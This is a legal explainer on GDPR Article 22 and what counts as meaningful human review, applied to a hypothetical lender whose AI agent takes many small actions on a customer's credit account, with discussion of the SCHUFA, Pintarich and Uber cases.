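# Legal tests for meaningful human review, and how they apply to AI agents that make many small decisions

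## The rule against decisions taken by machines alone, and why agents strain it

Data protection law in the European Union restricts decisions about people in which no human took a real part. A bank may let software judge a loan application, but if the software alone refuses the loan, the applicant has rights that she would lack if a bank employee had weighed her case. The main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Lawmakers elsewhere have set similar limits, with different wording for how much a human must do and how much must be at stake. Article 22's drafters had single events in mind, such as a refused loan or a failed job application. Companies now also use AI agents, which work towards a goal through a long series of small steps. Together, these steps can change a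 person's situation a good deal, even if no single step looks like a decision.

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, the organisation that decides the "why and how" of processing personal data, as ISW Legal's *Article 4 — Definitions* puts it. A processor acts on the controller's behalf. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Predicting which customers will miss a payment is profiling, but sorting them by age to get an overview is not. The legal scholar Bygrave writes in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that many and perhaps most of the systems Article 22 covers will involve profiling.

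### What Article 22 contains

Paragraph 1 gives a person the right not to face "a decision based solely on automated processing", a phrase that takes in profiling, if the decision has legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" him or her. Three things therefore have to be true at once:

1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which regulators take to mean that no human played a meaningful part in it. Such a decision is a solely automated decision.
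3. It has a significant effect: either a legal effect, meaning a change to someone's rights or duties, or an effect of similar weight.

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of decisions covered by Article 22: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment by software without any human intervention. If a decision fails any one of the article's conditions, Article 22 does not apply, but the rest of the GDPR still does.

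The rule is worded as a right, which could mean that a controller may let the machine decide until somebody objects. European regulators read it as a ban that binds the controller whether or not anybody objects. Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) report in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* that most legal writers agree with the regulators, as did district courts in The Hague and Amsterdam, though there is some dissent. The difference matters because few people object to a process they cannot see.

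Paragraph 2 lifts the ban in three situations. A controller may use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. These exceptions are broad, and Lazcoz and de Hert repeat another scholar's comparison of the article with Swiss cheese. A website can ask for consent, and a lender deals with its customers under contracts, although a given decision may not be necessary for a contract.

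Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention from the controller, express a point of view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the decision, the GDPR leaves the choice of safeguards to that statute. Under paragraph 4, a controller may base a solely automated decision on sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and must provide safeguards in either case.

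Article 22 thus involves humans at two points, which are easy to confuse. Meaningful human involvement comes before a decision takes effect, and if it is real enough, the decision is not solely automated and the ban does not apply. Human intervention on request comes after a machine has lawfully made a decision, when the person affected asks for someone to review it. Lazcoz and de Hert illustrate the difference with two examples from a 2020 European Commission policy paper. In one, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. In the other, software immediately rejects a credit card application, and a human must be available to review the rejection later.

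Article 22 is still in force in the EU, though there are proposals to amend it. The United Kingdom inherited the article when it left the EU and has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records.

### Where the rule came from

The rule against decisions taken by machines alone dates back at least to a French law on computing, files and freedoms. Parliament adopted the final text in December 1977, and France enacted it in January 1978. Article 2 of that text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), contains two bans. A court may not base a decision that involves an assessment of human conduct on automated processing that yields a profile of the person. A public authority or private company may not make such processing the *sole* basis of its decision. This second, looser ban is the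 ancestor of Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 3 of the French law gave people the right to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

Few countries followed, though Portugal did in 1991 and Spain in 1992 (Bygrave, 2000, *Minding the machine*). Article 15 of the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive then extended the rule to every member state. The directive left some choice about how to implement it. Norway, which is outside the EU but adopted the same rules, gave people a right to object, while Belgium enacted a prohibition.

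Article 15 had one more condition than Article 22 has now. The automated processing had to evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as creditworthiness, conduct or performance at work. In Bygrave's example, Article 15 covered a cash machine's refusal to pay out if it was based on an automated analysis of the customer's payment history. It did not cover a refusal because the account was empty, since that evaluates nothing about the customer's character. Bygrave likened the right to a house of cards because it depended on four conditions, each open to dispute.

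Bygrave now thinks the GDPR removed the requirement for profiling. On this reading, Article 22 covers automated processing in general, and profiling is only one form of it. Some lawyers still hold that profiling is required, as Bygrave and a co-author once did. The newer reading is more protective when software mixes fixed rules with judgments about people, because nobody has to prove which steps involved an evaluation.

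Three worries recur in this history. The earliest is that organisations would deal with a person's file instead of the person. When the European Commission first proposed a version of the rule in 1990, it described people losing any influence over decisions based only on their "data shadow". The American scholar Daniel Solove later compared this loss of power with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero faces an authority that neither reasons nor listens. Other lawyers began calling Article 15 the Kafkaesque provision.

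The Commission added a second worry in 1992. In a passage that Bygrave quotes, it wrote that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The word "solely" in the resulting rule most plainly covers decisions in which no person takes part, but a person who defers to a machine is present and signs the decision. The rule therefore addresses the worry only if a human who merely passes on the machine's result does not count as taking part.

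The remaining worry is that nobody would answer for the outcome. Bygrave finds that every generation of the rule reflects a concern that humans should keep responsibility for decisions that seriously affect other humans. Lazcoz and de Hert go further and treat this as the better reason for involving a human at all, because a named person with real authority makes it possible to hold the controller to account. Despite both worries, authorities and courts rarely enforced Article 15, and controllers found it easy to get around.

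### What an AI agent does

The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) defines an AI agent broadly as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal" (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026). A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text, including plans and commands for other software. In the narrower sense relevant here, an AI agent is a system built on such a model that uses tools and memory to plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, with little direction at each step.

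An agent works in a loop. Somebody gives it a goal, such as reducing missed payments on a set of accounts. The language model breaks the goal into smaller tasks and picks a tool for the first one. A tool is any software the agent can operate, such as a customer database, an email system or the control that changes a credit limit. The tool's result goes back into the model, which uses it to produce the next step. The agent can also store notes, some of which last for weeks and affect what it does when it next deals with the same customer. In larger systems, several agents divide the work and pass notes to one another.

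*Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR*, by the law firm Freshfields, describes an employee who gives an agent one instruction, to reschedule all client meetings affected by a new travel policy. The agent opens calendars, searches several systems and writes to clients, and no human makes a decision at any step. Freshfields also lists compounding errors as a risk, because each step in a long chain takes the previous step's output as given.

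By contrast, the lawmakers discussed cases in which someone asks for something and gets one answer at one moment. In the Commission's 1992 commentary, an employer rejects a job-seeker because of a computerised psychological test. A lender may approve an application on a score alone, but before refusing one it might withhold its final answer until someone has made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. In such cases, the human clearly belongs between the score and the answer.

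An agent that manages an existing customer relationship has no such moment, because nobody applied for anything and the steps have no natural end. The strain is not wholly new, since older software could also send reminders and cut limits automatically. But a person had usually written the older software's rule beforehand (after the third missed payment, lower the limit by £100) and could be asked why. With an agent, no one may have chosen the sequence of steps for a particular customer. Bygrave anticipated this in a footnote in 2000, writing that software agents might one day become so autonomous that it would be hard to link their behaviour to any particular human. He expected that it could probably still be linked to somebody in law.

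### The lender example

In a hypothetical case, a lender uses an AI agent to manage its customers' credit accounts. One customer has a credit limit of £2,000. Over 90 days the agent takes 60 actions on her account, and no employee looks at any of them at the time.

| Action | Number | Effect on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Timed message | 40 | One more message, at a moment the agent picked |
| Refusal to waive a £12 fee | 6 | £12 each time, £72 in all |
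| Cut to the credit limit | 5 | £100 each time, from £2,000 down to £1,500 |
| Routing to a slower support queue | 8 | A longer wait for help |
| Note on file: "unreliable payer" | 1 | None directly, but later steps read it |

On day 90, an employee of the lender approves 200 summaries that the agent wrote about different customers. This takes 20 minutes, or six seconds per summary. One of the approvals closes a customer's account.

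Something serious has plainly happened to her, and at the end a human approved it. Whether Article 22 applies is much less plain. (The sums are in pounds, but the same facts can be put to any country's law.)

The first question is what counts as a decision. A refusal to waive a fee looks like one because it rejects a request, while the choice to send a message at eight in the evening hardly does. The note is harder to classify. It takes no money from her and rules out no options, yet it may explain much of what followed. It is an upstream output, meaning a score, flag, ranking or note that an early step produces and a later step relies on. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, on a German credit agency, that a score can itself be a decision when a lender draws strongly on it, but a two-word remark in an agent's memory is quite different from a credit score.

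The point at which a human took part is also a problem. All 60 actions were fully automated, and most were small. The account closure was the only clearly serious event, and an employee approved it. If that six-second approval counts as enough human involvement, the closure falls outside Article 22, and the 60 actions may also fall outside it because each had too little effect on her. The lender would then owe her none of the safeguards in paragraph 3, even though software prepared or carried out everything that happened to her.

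That result depends on assessing each event separately. On the single-decision reading, each automated decision has to meet the legal test on its own, so earlier cuts don't change how a £100 cut is assessed. On the cumulative reading, a court or regulator may assess linked automated steps by their combined effect. In this case, the customer lost a quarter of her credit, paid £72 in fees, waited longer for help eight times and finally lost the account. The singular "a decision" in paragraph 1 favours the first reading, but Article 22 contains no rule either way about linked steps.

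## What counts as a decision

The GDPR restricts automated decisions but does not define "decision". If the word covers only the final act, such as a bank's refusal of a loan, a company can automate every earlier step and stay outside Article 22 as long as a person takes the last one. If it also covers earlier steps, a score or a note on file can fall under the article by itself. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) chose the broader meaning in a case about a credit score. Courts in Germany and Austria have since disagreed about how broadly that ruling applies.

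### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness. Its software assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and uses the group's past behaviour to estimate how likely the person is to repay. In July 2018, a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". The bank turned her down, although SCHUFA's records showed no missed payments.

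In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which elements went into the score and how they were weighted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA in June 2020. OQ appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was already a decision under Article 22.

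Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If SCHUFA had made no decision, it did not owe OQ that information.

On 7 December 2023 the Court held that a credit score can itself be a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The Court read "decision" broadly, partly because the GDPR's preamble says that a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that the term covers a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, so the Court treated the "solely automated" condition as met. On the effect on OQ, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that a score with that much influence affected her significantly, even though the bank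 refused the loan.

The Court applied the "solely automated" condition to the score, not to the refusal. Even if a bank employee had read OQ's file carefully, the score would still have been solely automated. On this approach, the employee's work matters only because it may show how heavily the bank relied on the score.

The Court's other main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the score would be merely a preparatory act and SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The bank could not explain it either, because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. Companies could then get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

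The Court's holding is narrower than its reasoning. It held that an automatically produced probability that a person will meet payment commitments is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. The Court also called Article 22(1) a "prohibition in principle" that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, confirming the regulators' reading. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions in paragraph 2, and the Court left the Wiesbaden judges to check whether a German statute on scoring provided one.

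### What the Court left open

The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly". It uses that word in the holding, refers to a "determining role" in the reasoning and relies on a finding about "almost all cases", without explaining whether these are the same standard. The language of the case was German, and the German holding says the contract must depend *maßgeblich* on the score, which is closer to "decisively". A bank that gives a score heavy weight among five factors draws strongly on it in ordinary English, but it is less certain that the bank's contracts depend decisively on the score.

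The Court also did not address how good a bank employee's review must be, including how long the reviewer should take, what the reviewer should know, or whether the reviewer must be free to disagree. Anyone arguing that a careless signature does not count as human involvement therefore needs to cite other authority.

Some commentary overstates what the Court held. PPC Land reports that the ruling established that credit scoring is prohibited decision-making when scores "substantially influence" whether businesses approve contracts. That omits the exceptions and sets a lower bar than the Court did. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* says the Court held that national courts must examine the score's role case by case. The ruling contains no such instruction, but it is a fair inference, because the Court took the bank's reliance on the score from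 the Wiesbaden court's findings and made its answer conditional on that reliance.

Because of that condition, a score is a decision if one bank uses it as a cut-off, but may not be one if another bank weighs it among other things. Nathan Genicot pointed out a difficulty with this a week after the ruling, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it cannot know what its customers will do with the score. Genicot suggests that every credit agency score could be treated as a decision. He mentions the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which agencies must disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are later used.

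### How courts have applied the test since

Several German regional courts, which hear such claims at first instance, have read the ruling broadly. PayTechLaw describes three of their judgments. In May 2024, the Leipzig court held that an abstract risk of decisive influence was enough. In March 2025, the Bamberg court inferred decisive influence from bank letters and from the fact that businesses pay for the score. It barred SCHUFA from scoring the claimant solely by automated means and awarded €1,000. A month later, the Bayreuth court (LG Bayreuth, 2025) presumed decisive influence unless SCHUFA could disprove it. The judges thought it highly unusual for a negative score not to end in refusal in automated mass business. They awarded €3,000 for several violations. SCHUFA said it would appeal all three judgments.

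The higher regional courts have been stricter. In September 2025, the Munich court explained its reasoning at length in a notice that it intended to dismiss a claimant's appeal (OLG München, *Keine Unterlassungs- und Schadensersatzansprüche wegen automatisierter Bonitätsscoreermittlung durch Wirtschaftsauskunftei*, 2025). The claimant had produced three rejections but could not prove the reasons for them. The judges considered a score that SCHUFA calculates but never passes on to be purely internal. If SCHUFA does pass it on, in their view, the claimant must prove that a particular decision depended decisively on it. They doubted that decisions usually do, because German law obliges lenders to consider income, assets and other circumstances as well.

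They also suggested that SCHUFA could avoid the ruling by having its customers promise by contract to give real weight to other factors. This is a weak point in the reasoning, because a promise is poor evidence of what a bank does in practice, and the CJEU relied on practice when it cited refusals in almost all cases.

OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) goes further, requiring, according to its published summary, that the automated decision take legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's ruling, in which a bank received the score and then refused the loan.

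In OQ's own case, the Wiesbaden court reached the opposite result, ruling in late 2025 that SCHUFA owed her an individual explanation of her score. PPC Land reports that TeamBank defended itself much as the Munich judges would have expected, by calling the score one factor among many, alongside income and existing debts. The court still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient. TeamBank used a scoring model made specially for this type of loan and queried it for every application. The two courts differ on the law, but they also had different evidence. The Wiesbaden judges knew how the bank used the score, while the claimant in Munich could show only that lenders had turned him down.

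Austria's highest administrative court interprets "decision" strictly. In Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), decided in June, a mail-order company had looked up a customer's score in 2019. A bad score could lead the company's system to automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments. A lower court thought that possibility was enough, but the Verwaltungsgerichtshof annulled the judgment because the lower court had not established that any concrete decision was made about this customer.

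Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a similar dispute a week later. ad-hocnews (2026) reports that the judges' preliminary view was that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making. Judgment is scheduled for 21 October 2026. A judgment that follows this view would bring Germany close to the Austrian position. The CJEU returned to credit scoring in February 2025 in *Case C‑203/22* (2025), known as Dun & Bradstreet, but that case concerned how much explanation a person can demand.

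German legislators have tried to make the question less pressing for credit agencies. A proposed section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act would give scoring its own statutory basis, which Article 22 allows. Bitkom (2026), a German digital industry association, supported the aim but argued in February that the draft would not provide legal certainty, and objected to its blanket ban on using address data. Such a statute would help credit agencies however the courts read "decision", but it would not settle whether a note written by a lender's own software counts as one.

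### Processes with more than two stages

OQ's case had two steps, a score and a refusal, but many processes have more. *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Reuben Binns and Michael Veale, 2021), published before the ruling, examined these longer processes and identified five complications, all relevant to AI agents.

With selective automation, a process can have adequate human input in general while some people receive none of it. Suppose a lender's staff study every borderline application, but software rejects the weakest ones by itself. The lender can truthfully say that its process involves a lot of human judgment, even though no employee considered the applications the software rejected. An AI agent can produce the same pattern without anyone planning it if it chooses which cases to bring to an employee.

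The law also does not make clear where in a process the decision lies. The CJEU has now answered this question for a score that a bank relies on heavily. Courts in Leipzig and Vienna disagree about whether a score must actually affect a person or only be capable of it. The Leipzig view lets a person object to a score because of its possible effects, while the Vienna view requires the person to first find out that it had one, which is difficult when the process is hidden.

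Early automated steps can rule out later outcomes even when a human has real input at the end. If software picks 20 of 500 job applications for a manager to read, the manager may choose carefully among the 20, but the software has already rejected the other 480. Binns and Veale's remaining point is that focusing on the final step distracts from the status of the earlier ones. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, thought this was perhaps the most significant of their five points, because earlier automated decisions shape the choices open to whoever decides last. Her example is software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. The estimate can inform human decisions about insurance, housing or credit and escape Article 22 because a human makes the final decision.

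Binns and Veale expected courts and regulators to struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. The disagreements since 2023 support them, even though they concern a process with only two steps. "Draws strongly" is harder to apply to longer chains. Suppose each step in a chain follows the one before it 90% of the time. After five links, the first step's lead has carried through to the end in only about 59% of cases (0.9^5). Each step would still appear to rely strongly on the one before it, but the first step would no longer determine the outcome "in almost all cases".

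A few months before the CJEU ruled, Davis and Schwemer (2023) proposed a more radical answer in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*. They would read "decision" to include recommendations, rankings, scores and other measures that lead to a particular result for a person. Their test case is a legal search tool that finds similar past cases to help a public employee decide on a welfare benefit. The employee's decision is usually treated as the only one, but they argue that the tool's output may be an earlier decision, made by automated means alone, that needs its own assessment.

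Article 22 gives them some support because its text does not limit it to final decisions. They begin with Bygrave's description of deciding as taking a particular attitude, opinion or stance towards a person. But Bygrave also distinguished a decision from the stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off" decision-making, and a search result looks more like preparation than a stance. A credit score fits the description more easily because it amounts to a view of the person.

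The obvious objection is that such a broad reading makes the word "solely" pointless, because the rule would apply even where a human makes the final decision. Davis and Schwemer reply that Article 22 covers only the machine's earlier decision, which is solely automated, and not the human's. They also see a practical advantage, because nobody would have to judge whether the human's involvement was "meaningful". The less the human contributes, the more of the effect comes from the machine's output, so an assessment of that effect already takes the human's part into account.

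The CJEU partly accepted the broad reading. It agreed that an upstream output can be a decision and looked to its effect, but it tied the result to the bank's heavy reliance on that output and did not extend it to recommendations in general. The broad reading also has a drawback, which its proponents acknowledge in part: the legal test then depends almost entirely on whether an effect is serious. That works for a credit score that can keep someone from getting a loan, but less well for an agent whose individual steps each have very little effect.

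### Software that applies a rule a person wrote

The GDPR does not define "decision", but the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has attempted a definition. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), updated on 31 March 2026, defines a decision as a conclusion or outcome "reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions taken or engage a person's rights. On its face, this covers upstream outputs more readily than the CJEU's test does, because it requires only that the conclusion *may* influence what happens next. The ICO's earlier guidance, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR on fairness*, was narrower and told organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the serious effect.

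Under the ICO's draft, a system makes a decision only if it assesses something about the person from their data, not if it just applies a rule that someone fixed beforehand. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the shop has made the decision, and the till that rejects a card only carries it out. But a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour, and then blocks a lease, has made a decision about that person.

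This brings back something close to the 1995 directive's evaluation requirement, which Bygrave thinks the GDPR dropped. Under the ICO's distinction, his example of a cash machine that refuses a customer because the account is empty would be in the same category as the shop.

Companies that use agents will want to rely on the exclusion, since most of them can produce a written policy. Whether it helps them depends on how much judgment the policy requires. An agent that follows the policy "After the third missed payment, lower the limit by £100" is applying a rule, because there is nothing left to judge. An agent that follows "Waive the fee for customers in good standing who had a reasonable excuse" has to read the customer's history, decide what good standing means and assess the excuse, which is much closer to the lettings platform. Most policies that companies write for staff are of this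 second kind, because the companies were counting on staff to use judgment, and the policies still require judgment when a language model applies them.

Fixed rules are harder to classify when they depend on an earlier judgment. Suppose the lender has a rule refusing fee waivers to anyone with the note "unreliable payer" on file. A human wrote the rule, and each refusal only applies it. But the agent evaluated the customer when it wrote the note. If a regulator examined only the refusals, the exclusion would place them entirely outside the law's scope. It therefore makes sense to treat the note as the decision, and the draft's definition is broad enough to cover it.

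The exclusion is also in tension with another part of the same draft. The ICO does not accept designing a system as meaningful human involvement, because design happens long before anyone makes a decision about a particular person. A human who sets a rule in advance also acts before the individual case, yet the ICO treats that human as having made the decision. The difference has to be that a specific rule fixes the outcome for everyone it covers, whereas a design leaves the outcome to the system. A general instruction such as "reduce missed payments" also leaves the outcome to the system, so a lender that relied on the exclusion would need to show, for each action, that its policy allowed only one result.

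### A machine's output as no decision at all

Australian administrative law has gone in nearly the opposite direction. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Full Federal Court, 2018), a tax officer had entered details into a template, and a computer had produced a letter. The taxpayer understood the letter to mean that the tax office would waive further interest if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the office later pursued the interest. Two of the three judges found that the office had never made a decision to waive it. In their view, a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of that conclusion, and the officer had not reached a conclusion to waive the interest.

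Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology. If machines now make decisions without human mental input, the law should be able to recognise them. He was also concerned about people who receive an official letter and reasonably act on it.

*Pintarich* concerned public officials and would not govern a private lender, but it shows why a definition's purpose matters. Article 22 protects people because no human took a real part in the decision. If a decision requires human thought, people have nothing to challenge when no human was involved. None of the lender agent's 60 actions would count as a decision, since nobody thought about any of them. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's output as the responsible official's own decision.

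Australia's 2024 privacy amendments instead create a transparency duty, which starts on 10 December 2026. It applies where an organisation has arranged for a computer program to use personal information to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related to" making one. The duty covers only decisions that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The organisation must describe in its privacy policy the kinds of personal information and decisions involved.

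This wording avoids much of the European dispute, because a program can trigger the duty without making the decision. A score that a bank employee reads before refusing a loan would be a natural example. An early note in an agent's memory is a less certain one. The note may be substantially related to a later account closure, but if a dozen steps lie between the two, a company could argue that the relation is not direct. The duty only requires a general description in a privacy policy. The customer has no right to an explanation of her own case or to have a person reconsider it.

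### Which of the agent's 60 actions are decisions

The answers below apply the two most developed tests, the CJEU's and the ICO's, to the lender example. Neither body has ruled on facts like these, so the answers are inferences from their reasoning. They cover only whether there is a decision, not how serious its effect is.

| Action | CJEU's approach | ICO's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cuts to the credit limit | Probably: each changes what she may borrow | Yes, unless a fixed rule dictated the cut |
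| 6 refusals to waive a fee | Probably: each turns down a request | Yes, unless a fixed rule dictated the refusal |
| 8 routings to a slower queue | Possibly, as a "measure" | Yes, if the agent assessed her to choose the queue |
| 40 timed messages | Doubtful | Probably, if the agent analysed her habits to pick the moment |
| 1 note, "unreliable payer" | Only if something later draws strongly on it | Yes: it evaluates her and may influence later actions |

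The messages look odd in the right-hand column, but the ICO also treats a video service's choice of what to recommend as a decision, though typically not a significant one. The CJEU described decisions as acts that have legal effects or affect people to a similar degree, so an act that does neither hardly qualifies. For the messages, the difference between the two approaches matters little in practice.

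The note is the closest thing in the example to a SCHUFA score, because software produced it by evaluating how reliably a person pays, the person cannot see it, and later steps use it. A Dutch case offers another parallel. It concerned SyRI, a government system that produced risk reports on individuals to detect welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the court found such a report to have a significant effect on the person even though it had no legal effect. The court declined to say whether the report met Article 22's definition of an automated decision.

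The lender has two good arguments against the comparison. First, SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and much of the CJEU's concern was that neither would have to explain the score. That concern is weaker here because the lender holds both the note and the records of what followed. But the CJEU's broad reading of "decision" also rests on the wording and purpose of Article 22, which don't depend on how many companies are involved. Second, the lender could follow the Munich court and argue that the note is purely internal. But the Munich judges meant a score that never reaches anyone who could act on it, and the lender's own agent acted on the note.

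The customer's bigger problem is proving that the note played a determining role. In OQ's case, the court had a finding about how banks behaved. The equivalent here would be to compare customers who have the note with otherwise similar customers who don't. If the agent refuses nearly every waiver for the first group and few for the second, the note plays a determining role in those refusals. The lender could also rerun the agent on her records with the note deleted and see whether it still cuts her limit. Only the lender can run either test, yet on the Munich and Austrian approach the customer must connect the note to a particular outcome before she can count on an explanation.

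The most important outcome is the closure of her account on day 90. An employee approved it after spending about six seconds on a summary the agent had written. If the summary repeated the words "unreliable payer" and the closure depended on them, she can argue from SCHUFA that the note itself was the decision. The employee's approval would then not take the case outside Article 22, because no employee helped write the note.

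## What makes human involvement meaningful

If the note on the customer's file is not a decision in its own right, her case turns on the employee who approved the closure of her account. The GDPR does not define how much a human has to do for a decision to fall outside Article 22. European regulators and courts have worked it out case by case, and the UK and California have recently adopted legal definitions. Most of the resulting tests use some or all of these five parts:

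1. Authority: the person can change the outcome.
2. Competence: the person understands the subject and the system well enough to disagree with it.
3. Information: the person considers the data that bear on the case, and not only the machine's conclusion.
4. Timing: the person acts before the decision takes effect.
5. Judgment: the person actually weighs the individual case.

A company can arrange authority, competence, information and timing in advance, but judgment depends on what the reviewer does with each file. Even with the other four in place, a reviewer may click "approve" without thinking.

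### The European guidelines

European authorities usually start from guidelines known as WP251. The Article 29 Working Party, made up of the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version in February 2018, and its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed it. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* reproduces the central passage, in which the working party wrote that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies profiles generated by software and has no actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

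For human involvement to count, the controller must ensure that it is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the working party's example of sufficient involvement, software produces a recommendation, and a human reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding. Controllers should record how much a human is involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the GDPR requires for riskier processing.

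The guidelines cover timing outside this passage. Lazcoz and de Hert cite the working party's example of a bank that considers a credit score before granting a mortgage. In that example, people do their part before the bank applies any decision to the borrower. Lazcoz and de Hert conclude that human involvement has to come before the legal or similarly serious effect.

Guidelines are not law, and one could argue for a much lower bar. "Solely" ordinarily means "with nothing else", so a single human click might be enough to make a decision not solely automated. Some scholars thought courts might accept such nominal involvement, citing a 2014 judgment on SCHUFA's credit reports in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice interpreted the 1995 directive. Lazcoz and de Hert reject the low bar because any company could then escape Article 22 by paying someone to click, leaving the article with almost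 no protective force. The low bar would also ignore the European Commission's worry in 1992 that people defer to computers. Courts in Amsterdam have since followed the guidelines, but Lazcoz and de Hert question how much this settles, because "meaningful" is vague.

The AEPD has tried to define "meaningful" more precisely by dividing it into criteria an auditor could check. On authority, it gives the example of a prison officer handling a parole request. The file contains an algorithm's prediction of whether the prisoner will reoffend, and a judge decides. The officer can't change the prediction or the decision, so the officer's involvement doesn't count as meaningful. On competence, it says that disputing an automated diagnosis requires a health professional from the relevant specialty.

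The AEPD also asks about independence, which the central passage of WP251 does not mention. Reviewers may have the power to overrule a system but be reluctant to use it, perhaps because their employer has invested heavily in the system, limits how many results they may dispute, or puts them at a disadvantage when they dispute one. Asking about independence fits WP251's requirement of actual influence, because a power that reviewers are afraid to use does not influence results.

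Reviewers need time as well. In the AEPD's example, a qualified person with full authority has to check 100 hundred-page reports a day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, which is more than anyone can read. Reviewers also lack time when a decision takes effect too quickly for anyone to step in, such as whether someone can board a flight.

### Reviewers who did not count

The best-known ruling on token review is the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's April 2023 decision in a case about Uber drivers. Uber had deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their income from the platform. It said its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after a fraud signal. Two members of the team had to agree on a deactivation, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. A lower court had accepted this as enough human involvement, but the appeal court did not.

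The judges held that Uber had not shown that the team's work was "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber had not contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. It also gave no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent. The deactivations were therefore solely automated, according to a summary by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, notes that the court granted most of the requests for information in this and two linked cases but turned down one driver.

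Uber lost this point because it could not show what the Kraków team had contributed. The court did not find that the team had never looked at the files. The ruling is consistent with the GDPR's accountability principle, which requires a controller to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Having two reviewers did not help, since Uber could not show what either had considered.

Under the Munich court's approach to SCHUFA, the customer in the lender example would have to prove that the note on her file influenced the outcome, whereas under the Amsterdam court's approach to human review, the lender would have to prove that its employee's involvement was meaningful. She may therefore do better to challenge the approval than to argue that the note was the decision.

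In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers whom its software flagged for suspected fraud or who had low customer ratings. Suspected fraud led to a temporary block, while low ratings could lead to a permanent one. *Automated decisions* (2026), by CNIL, the French authority that had received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

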